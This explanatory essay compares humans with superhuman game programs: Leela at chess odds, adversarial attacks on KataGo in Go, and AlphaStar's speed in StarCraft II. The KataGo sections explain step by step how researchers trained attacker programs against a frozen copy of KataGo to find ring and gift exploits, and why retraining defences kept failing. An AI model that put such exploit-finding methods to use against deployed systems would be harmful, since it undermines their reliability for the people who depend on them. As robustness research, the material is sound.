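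Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 games at rook odds. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so this score gave it a performance rating of 2321. That is above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title, one step below International Master. Against titled players alone, it performed at 2417. Twelve of the seventeen were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

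Converting the extra rook took very accurate play. The organisers checked the games with Stockfish, using a Lichess measure that gives 100 per cent for perfect moves. Every winner scored at least 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage bit by bit until its opponent made a serious error that brought the game close, and then won as the opponent made further small errors. The five humans who beat it simplified into winning endgames, which was also titotal's plan, but they played at a much higher level.

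The same program had played 59 blitz games at rook odds, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points above its 2321 in slow games, mostly because people play better with more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the usual difference between these speeds at about 500 points, so the larger gap suggests that time matters a little more in odds games than in normal ones.

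From these results, Kaufman estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2400, the level of an International Master, to score 50 per cent in classical games at rook odds, and about 2600, a strong grandmaster, at knight odds. With half the starting time (45+30), he would add about 100 points to each estimate.

The rook estimate is based on 31 games, but the knight estimate is much less certain. Kaufman cites Leela's win in Jerusalem against the top-rated player there, an International Master rated 2463, but a single game is weak evidence. Benjamin's match implies a rating of only about 2430 for Leela at knight odds, and eight games is also a small sample. The developers improved Leela the month after that match by adding search-contempt, so 2600 is plausible. A classical match against a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be a better test.

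### Larger handicaps

Several handicaps fall between knight odds and full queen odds. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela won over 86 per cent of the points in the first 300 games, which were played at roughly three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move.

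Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one other player, Felix Xie, came near an even score, with 25 points to Leela's 32. Human wins took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often played for blocked positions, where the human could make progress only by giving back material, and many players then failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead. At this slower speed, Leela's performance rating was about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale. It used a network trained for rook odds, so a dedicated network might have done better.

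In the next challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, Leela plays without its knights. The prize goes to the first titled player to reach a positive overall score at 3+0 with at least ten wins. Kaufman expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's blitz strength. It is unclear whether anyone has claimed the prize.

In slow games, two knights are much harder for Leela to give. In Jerusalem it won one such game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. Three of the five games were against young players who were probably underrated, and one of the draws followed a computer crash. Kaufman thinks Leela would score evenly against established adults rated closer to 2000, some 400 points below his estimate for rook odds.

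### A piece is worth more to a stronger player

The same handicap closes a larger rating gap between strong players than between weak ones. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates who would make an even match at knight odds:

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Value of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

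When the weaker side is about as strong as an International Master, he puts the value at around 1,000 points. For average eight-year-olds it may be only 50. Weak players leave pieces where the opponent can take them for free, often several times in a game, so one extra piece at the start has little effect on the result. Strong players rarely do this and know how to turn an extra knight into a win. Similarly, in Go the same head start decides more games between strong players than between beginners.

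Extra material helps a weaker player only as far as they can use it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when he had an extra queen, because he blundered his pieces away. As an adult, he used the same advantage to beat a far stronger player.

One of titotal's results looks inconsistent with Kaufman's scale, by which material should be worth little to a player rated about 1100. Two bishops were enough to bring titotal level with Stockfish, which he put some 2,450 points above himself. This is partly because Stockfish is poorly suited to odds games. Leela at queen odds was nearly 600 points stronger than Stockfish even before it had a specialised network. The 2,450-point gap is also a doubtful extrapolation.

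### Games against ordinary players

Lichess has a very large number of odds games played by non-masters. By 6 December 2025, the five Leela odds programs had played just over a million games, almost 700,000 of them at queen odds. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen collected games played by the version that gives away two or more pieces and sorted them by handicap, time control and the human's rating. The fourteen handicaps range from two knights to a queen and both rooks.

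Gillen tended to win somewhat more often than the data predicted, and he suspects that the data overstate Leela's strength. People who win consistently may stop playing or choose a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Because Leela moves fast, people may copy its pace and play worse than usual. A reader adds that the games don't affect anyone's rating, so people may resign early and start again. When Gillen tried to estimate Leela's rating at each handicap, he thought the results were perhaps a couple of hundred points too high. At the smaller handicaps, Leela had faced too few strong opponents for him to estimate the rating at which a player would score evenly against it. A single user had played more than a thousand of the games in one group at the largest handicap.

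The data may also understate what a program could do. Another reader points out that the developers had trained networks only for knight and queen odds at that time, so Leela played most of the other handicaps without a network trained for them. Gillen expects moderate further gains from deeper searches and from adapting to the habits of individual opponents instead of an average human.

One reader, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, needed around 70 games at 5+3 to work out how to score more than half against Leela at queen odds. Another, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess in his life, gave up at queen odds after several losses. He then played with Leela missing both bishops and both knights. After a few losses and a stalemate, he won his ninth game by trading pieces and checking each of the program's few remaining moves.

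### How far the threshold moved

Whether a human can win at queen odds depends on the program as well as the human's skill. In 2023 titotal easily beat Stockfish at queen odds, but a player of his strength would have had an expected score of about 24 per cent against Leela at the same handicap in early 2024. If Leela has gained another 300 rating points since then, he would now score about 5 per cent. By December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project was reporting that a human needed to be almost as strong as an International Master to break even at queen odds in blitz.

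The developers improved the results by training on the handicap, modelling how humans go wrong, and changing the search so that it kept using that model. They didn't need a program that was better at normal chess, where Stockfish was already far beyond every human in 2023. Measuring the value of a queen with the strongest available engine would have given an answer that was wrong by at least several hundred rating points. A test with a program not adapted to the task gives only a lower bound on the disadvantage that a skilled side can overcome.

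But titotal's main claim still holds, because there is still a handicap at which each level of human player breaks even. It was about a knight for Benjamin, if he had an hour to think, and roughly four minor pieces for the near-beginner. Better training can raise these amounts but can't remove the limit, because a program in a lost position still depends on its opponent's mistakes, and a player with a large enough lead can make many and still win. Progress has also been uneven. By the time of the Jerusalem games, the network for rook odds had gone a year without a better replacement, and the recent gains at that handicap had come from the search.

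A weaker side that must not lose a single game needs considerably more material than the amount that makes a match even. Xiong won his match but still gave up 14 points out of 34. Even against Stockfish, which was bad at giving odds, titotal lost one game in ten with an extra queen.

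## How humans beat superhuman programs by finding their weaknesses

Shin Jin-seo took two handicap stones in his match against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on a research team, gave a KataGo program nine stones and still won. Pelrine used a weakness that Wang, Gleave and colleagues had found by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

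### Capture and living groups

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group with two separate enclosed holes, called eyes, is alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is normally dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board because the owner can't save them and the opponent has more valuable moves to play.

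Dead stones can come back to life if the stones around them die first. Suppose White has a small dead group and Black's stones form a closed ring around it. White then surrounds the ring from the outside. Black can easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside. But if Black keeps playing elsewhere, White eventually fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring at once.

### The cyclic attack

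Against the cyclic attack, KataGo usually plays elsewhere on the board for too long. Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo played Black and used 1,600 search visits per move. The attacking program opened badly, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the attacker started a small square group, which any good player would consider dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere the attacker stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

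From move 74, the attacker spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the black stones that had enclosed the square. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that even someone who had played for only a few months might find. After that move, it could no longer save the ring or win the game. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent most of the way through, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

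David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the cause may be how the network counts liberties. It seems to pass information about them from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

To test whether the shape matters, Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions in which swapping the colours of two stones broke the ring. The swap didn't change the liberties, the best moves, or which groups were alive or dead. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it doesn't prove Wu's account of the mechanism. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo had seen few of them in self-play.

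### Training against a frozen copy

The researchers could show any position to a frozen copy of KataGo and read its network's output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. Their attacker began with random play and trained only on games against this copy. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to choose the reply. A self-play program's search instead uses the program's own network for both players. The attacker's search could therefore find moves that were generally bad but worked against KataGo.

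An attacker that starts out playing randomly loses every game to KataGo and has little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it against a weak version from early in KataGo's training. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search visits.

Their first result was the pass attack. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in these games have no such step, so a few of the attacker's hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting. KataGo passed as if it were far ahead, and the attacker then passed too and won on the count. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It won only about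 15 per cent when KataGo used eight visits per move.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the pass attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. Training a new attacker against this repaired version produced the cyclic attack. It needed about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and it also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's search visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
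|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made its losing mistake with 1,600. But the attacker also learned to set deeper traps. When the attacker played the version with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six for the weaker version. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

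The attacker is a poor Go player. On KGS, a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. In those games, its search assumed that its opponent would reply as KataGo does. The team doubts that better predictions would have let it win, because it does badly even against versions of KataGo it did not train against.

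The attack also works against other programs, though much less often. According to *Transfer*, on the same website, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should be superhuman. An ordinary 17-kyu player would expect to win none, so these few wins are evidence that the programs share the weakness. The rates are low partly because the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies.

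### Pelrine's games

Pelrine studied the attacker's game records and then played without any help from a computer.

| Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on KGS | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | won in every case |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | won |

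The wins at 100,000 visits show that a human can carry out the attack at that level, but they don't show how reliably. In his one loss to JBXKata005, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

In each game, Pelrine built a small group for the program to enclose, surrounded the enclosing stones, and tried to make the capture certain before the program's search found the danger. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This takes skill, but far less than outplaying KataGo in a normal game. Other people have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which is from the Chinese company Tencent.

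Pelrine scored much better against Leela Zero than the attacking program did. The program had learned what worked on KataGo in particular, while Pelrine understood the idea well enough to adapt it to an opponent that played somewhat differently.

### Three defences

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He selected positions with rings under attack, and about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games then started from them. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

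Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. The table gives their main results, with the original attack for comparison. The last column shows the attacker's total training compute as a share of its target's. (They estimate KataGo's own compute as higher than the earlier study did, which is why the original attack appears here at 10 per cent instead of 14.)

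| Program under attack | Attack | Target's search visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
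| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer program | New ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

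#### Training on attack positions

Wu had trained KataGo's December 2023 network on ring positions for a year. One new attacker learned to use the gift attack against it, which needs no ring. The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups becomes alive again. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack stops working well when KataGo searches much beyond 1,000 visits.

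In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker further, with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the May network. The attacker learned to form a larger, more oblong ring and beat the May network in more than half of games, even at 65,536 visits.

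#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play normal Go well. With at least 16 visits, it usually learned to beat the current attacker and continued to beat the earlier ones.

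After nine rounds, the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had played no part in the earlier rounds won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence had made successful attacks harder to find. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the undefended version won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one.

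Stopping a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. But an attacker trained after the defence was finished usually won again. These experiments therefore show that a defender who stops learning is vulnerable to new attacks, not that attack takes less compute than defence in general.

#### A different kind of network

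Wu had suggested that KataGo's weakness might come from its convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbouring areas of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

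A ring attacker beat the transformer program in 78 per cent of games. The table lists the attack's compute as 467 per cent, but most of that went into the original attacker, which the team then trained further. The extra training took about three-quarters of the compute used for the transformer program. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits.

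The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The team also mentions that another group's hybrid of the two designs handled ring positions better but still made errors.

#### What the programs failed to learn

KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on but not rings in general. The attackers succeeded by changing the ring's size, its place on the board, or the shape of the group inside. A human who knows how to defend against one ring can almost certainly defend against any other by capturing the stones inside it in time.

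Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. Since neither side deliberately builds rings, nothing in training corrects the error. The researchers can't rule out a broader problem with neural networks. In their training runs, the programs became easier to attack as they became stronger at ordinary Go, so waiting for a stronger version is not a promising fix.

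Pelrine could still beat the defended programs, but it was harder. He beat the December 2023 network with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Another ring took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The transformer program was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

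The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. The team left out the larger and stronger networks that KataGo's developers had just begun to release, because adapting its software would have taken too much work. The results therefore don't show how easy KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks are to attack.

### OpenAI Five's public trial

OpenAI Five played far more human opponents than KataGo did in these experiments. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play Dota 2 against it. The program won over 99 per cent of the games, but a few teams beat it repeatedly.

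Repeated wins are unlikely to be luck. A team with a 1 per cent chance of winning each game would win three or more games in only about one of every 9,000 ten-game runs. Some of the successful teams may have been very good at Dota 2, and others may have found a method that kept working. The overall win rate doesn't show which explanation is correct for which team. It is also a poor measure of how safe the program was against its most dangerous opponents, because one team that wins every time barely lowers an average that includes thousands of easy wins.

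### What the human wins depended on

KataGo's opponents could use the same trick again because the program did not learn between games. JBXKata005 lost 14 games to Pelrine in essentially the same way, and a human professional would have become suspicious after one or two. When Wu retrained KataGo on an attack, that particular attack soon stopped working. Libratus's developers used a similar remedy in poker by having the program repair its weak points overnight during a match.

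The attackers could also lose repeatedly with almost no penalty. The ring attacker trained for 545 million steps and struggled against KataGo when it used search until nearly 500 million. Pelrine tried one of the rings more than 20 times and succeeded once. Someone who had to win the first game, or who lost something valuable with each defeat, could not have used this approach.

Most of the attackers' success required a copy of the target. The attacker could consult KataGo's network when planning each move, and it won far less often against Leela Zero, which it could not consult. But Pelrine learned the method from games against KataGo and then used it to beat Leela Zero, so keeping a program secret is weak protection if similar programs are public.

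Players had used KataGo for games and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. Once they published the attacker's games, other people could repeat the attack without training a program of their own. The published games also helped the defence, because Wu built his training positions from them.

Pelrine's results show that people can beat a program far stronger than themselves if they can first practise on it or learn from someone who has. They are not evidence that a skilled human would find such a weakness during a first encounter, and three years of public use had not revealed this one.

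### Whether "superhuman" is still the right word

Pelrine's 14–1 score is an obvious reason to stop calling these programs superhuman. The usual objection, that a computer found the attack using thousands of days of processor time and Pelrine only carried it out, isn't very convincing. Chess players also prepare with engines, and a player who wins with a prepared move gets the full point. Pelrine also had no fixed sequence of moves to memorise, and had to build the trap afresh in every game.

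A better defence of the word "superhuman" is that it describes ordinary play. KataGo beats everyone who tries to play good Go, and the ring attack doesn't change this. The title *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* uses the word in this sense.

Tseng and colleagues call a system that meets the stricter standard "human-robust". Such a system never reaches a point where someone who could see everything would do better to hand the decision to an ordinary skilled human. A point counts against the system only if the human could do substantially better consistently and on purpose, without knowing how the game turned out. KataGo fails this test badly. Just before the attacker's move 189, an amateur could have taken over its position, saved the ring and won.

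No human champion would pass the same test if a program replaced the amateur, because KataGo could take over from Shin Jin-seo at many points in an even game and do better. The test is still useful because it identifies mistakes that people would not make, which an owner who trusts the program's average results will not expect.

"Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's average play accurately but not its worst play. KataGo is superhuman against a professional who has never heard of the ring attack, but it was not against Pelrine, who knew how to use it.

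### Human weaknesses

Programs can learn human weaknesses too. The developers of the Leela odds programs had no human opponent whose play stayed fixed to train them against, but networks that imitate human players were a good enough substitute.

People have an advantage over a frozen program because they can adapt during a series of games, as some of Leela's opponents did. But knowing about a weakness doesn't always remove it. A chess player who knows that Leela sets traps may still fall into one with ten seconds left on the clock, whereas anyone who knows about the ring in Go can avoid it with a single capture.

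## Speed and strategic quality in real-time games

In a real-time strategy game, both players give orders while the game runs, so a player who stops to think falls behind. A chess player who is short of time still gets to make every move, because the opponent has to wait for it.

Most research on real-time games uses StarCraft II. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings and must scout for the rest. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the main paper on DeepMind's program AlphaStar, reports that a game of about ten minutes takes thousands of actions. AlphaStar has around 10^26 possible choices at each step.

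StarCraft players distinguish macro, which is running the economy and choosing what to build, from micro, which is controlling units in battle. Good micro can replace a good plan. Suppose two armies of four identical units meet, and each unit can take four hits and lands one hit per second. One player gives four well-timed orders, one per second, that make all the units fire at the same target. The other player's units spread their hits evenly across the enemy army. The first player destroys one unit per second and wins in four seconds. The other army lands 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 hits in that time but destroys nothing, because no single unit takes four of them.

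### Counting actions

The usual measure of a player's speed, actions per minute (APM), includes many commands that achieve nothing. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at the fastest moments of the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in one game and found him switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his own play, his rate rose from 50 to 130 APM and he played about as well as before.

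Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out commands that have no effect. It can still exaggerate how fast people play, because someone who holds down a key can repeat a useful command many times a second. Neither EPM nor raw actions per minute measures accuracy. A human has to hit a small moving unit with a mouse pointer, but AlphaStar specified the unit and the destination directly and never misclicked.

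### The exhibition games

In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against MaNa, and won all ten. MaNa was among the ten strongest players of Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO normally played Zerg, another race, but used Protoss for the match. AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results on 24 January, gives the program's average as 277 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It did not have to move a camera around the map as humans do, and received details of every visible unit at once. (It could not see through the fog that hides unscouted areas.)

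On the day of the announcement, MaNa played a live game against a new version that did have to move a camera, and he won. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, he scouted carefully and built an army to counter the one unit type AlphaStar relied on. A reader there suggested that 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it would be a fairer summary than 10–1.

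One game isn't enough to establish that the camera caused the loss. The new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa notes that earlier agents with about seven days of training lost 94 per cent of their games against the December agents. MaNa also found that the program responded badly to repeated raids, and the December versions may have had the same weakness. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were the main causes, but doesn't rule out the weakness against raids.

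### The critics' case and DeepMind's reply

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions, both in strategy and in controlling units, rather than through faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. Critics replied that average action rates don't show what happens in battle. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa 270, and AlphaStar's highest five-second rate was also lower, at 495 APM against 615. But MaNa peaked early in the game, with empty key presses, while AlphaStar peaked in the fight that probably won it the game, with precise orders to move, shoot and use special abilities.

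Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 recorded games between professionals. Humans typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM) in combat, and he couldn't confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450 without padding the count with unnecessary actions. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat on 14 occasions, and its peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. One human won a professional game with a combat peak of 215. Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat and says he is no expert at the game, but the difference is large enough that a few misjudgements wouldn't eliminate it.

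DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed, but loosely. Oriol Vinyals explained on Reddit that the cap was 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over a minute. AlphaStar could therefore make 50 accurate actions in the five seconds that mattered most and act less at other times. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong post that summarises an essay by Aleksi Pietikäinen, claims bursts of more than 1,000 APM for five seconds. That would exceed the cap, so Pietikäinen was presumably counting differently. The criticism doesn't depend on his figure, since Korzekwa's lower one is already beyond what Korzekwa saw humans do.

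Boing Boing also reported Pietikäinen's theory about why the cap was so generous. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and would have picked up people's useless clicking. If it couldn't unlearn the habit, a strict cap would have left it too few actions to play well. With a loose cap, it could use the extra actions for superhuman control. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons, and the argument about combat speed doesn't depend on it.

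DeepMind's best evidence was that a version with the camera became nearly as strong as one without it in internal games. But both versions had the same fast control, so the comparison doesn't show how much speed mattered. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's, and that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's average action rate. MaNa said the games had made him realise how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Much of that doesn't work against a program with perfect control, however good or bad its plans are.

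### AlphaStar with tighter limits

DeepMind consulted professional players when it set the limits for the version of AlphaStar described in Nature in October 2019. One of them, TLO, joined the team and is an author of the paper. AlphaStar could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier allowance. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it chose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It also had to use the in-game camera. TLO wrote that its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places.

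This version of AlphaStar played all three races anonymously on the European ladder, where the game's owner, Blizzard, matches players of similar strength. Its rating was higher than that of 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players. The table gives its results and the effective action rates of AlphaStar and human players.

| Race | AlphaStar's ladder rating | Games won | AlphaStar's EPM, average (maximum) | Humans' EPM, average (maximum) |
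|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 187 (587) | 165 (1,814) |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 183 (571) | 174 (873) |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 211 (823) | 205 (4,166) |

AlphaStar was slightly faster than the humans on average but much slower at its peak. The human maximum of 4,166 actions per minute must come largely from held-down keys, since nobody makes 70 separate decisions a second. AlphaStar's lower peak is therefore weaker evidence of a fair contest than it appears.

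The ladder games don't show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals under these limits. Vinyals and colleagues report no new match against them, and Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes the program as beating all but the very best humans. Vinyals and colleagues give TLO's rating as about 6,334. By their formula, he would win about 54 per cent of games against an opponent with AlphaStar's Protoss rating and 81 per cent against one with its Zerg rating. In December he had lost 5–0 to the faster program, though he wasn't playing his usual race.

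Human opponents also played AlphaStar without knowing it, and Vinyals and colleagues say that the test doesn't measure how well it would do against players who could study it over many games. Korzekwa watched games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar. In these games, the suspected AlphaStar sometimes walled itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its units into a bottleneck, or stuck to a failing tactic. Someone who repeatedly played the same unchanged version could probably have exploited such habits, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

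### Separating speed from strategy

One way to separate speed from strategic quality is to vary the number of actions a program may take and measure how its strength changes. Vinyals and colleagues did this with a simplified AlphaStar that had less training and used only one map and one race. They rated each agent on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the best non-cheating opponent built into StarCraft II scores 603.

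| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| No actions | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Even at a tenth of the normal limit, or about 26 actions a minute, the agent was far above the built-in opponent. Going from 10 to 50 per cent gained it 391 points, but the next doubling gained only 4. (These aren't chess points. The paper gives two versions of its formula, which put the win rate for a 400-point lead at 73 or 84 per cent, compared with 91 in chess.)

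A player with no speed limit can always choose to act slowly, so the best possible unlimited player is at least as good as the best limited one. The fall at the bottom of the table therefore doesn't mean that extra speed is harmful. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training perfecting unit control and learned fewer strategies. With longer training, the unlimited agent might have performed best. The test also compares programs with one another, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 10–0 result against professionals came from speed.

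AlphaStar's progress on the ladder is better evidence that it had learned more than fast clicking. When trained only to imitate human games, it had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of players. League training against other agents raised the average to about 6,050, with AlphaStar still playing through the same kind of interface. Some of that gain may still come from more accurate unit control, which a limit on the number of actions does not prevent.

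A stricter test would hold the program clearly below human speed. If it still won, its decisions would have to be better, but a loss would tell us less because the limit might have been too harsh. Adding a delay before each action also handicaps the program, but it mainly removes quick reactions and leaves long-term plans intact.

Researchers could also compare the decisions directly. In chess, they can use a stronger engine to check which move was better, but StarCraft has no equivalent. There, they can have the same program carry out two planners' orders, so that any difference in results comes from the plans.

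None of these methods fully separates speed from strategic quality. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that people can click fast enough to control units one by one if they already know where to click, and that they are slow because they have to work out what to do. On this view, AlphaStar's speed was partly quick thinking, and giving it a mechanical arm and a mouse would not have removed its advantage. But making many simple decisions quickly is a different ability from making one difficult decision well.

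### Language models that think too slowly

Recent programs built on large language models have the opposite problem. They can discuss strategy in ordinary language, but a battle may be over before they answer. *Orak* (2025), a set of tests based on 12 video games, normally pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks. When the researchers let the game keep running, all three models they tested failed at the hard level.

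At the easy level, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had perfect scores with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score without them. GPT-4o took 27.2 seconds per response, so it could respond about 22 times in a ten-minute game. AlphaStar could take 22 actions in five seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99.2 seconds per response, so it could respond only about six times in the whole game. GPT-4o mini was the fastest of the three at 19.6 seconds but also lost its perfect score, so speed alone didn't determine the ranking.

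Most of this research measures progress against StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which have ten levels. The top three cheat, for example by seeing more of the map. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists level 7, called Elite, as the highest that doesn't cheat. DeepMind put Elite at about the level of a human in the gold league, the third lowest of seven leagues.

*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) reported the first wins by a language model against Elite. Its agent, GPT-3.5 with expert advice in its instructions, won 75 per cent of its games at level 6. Later that year, *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) described a small model trained to give detailed, low-level orders, which won 73 per cent of its games against Elite. In August 2026, *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) was still testing its agent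 at levels 5 and 6.

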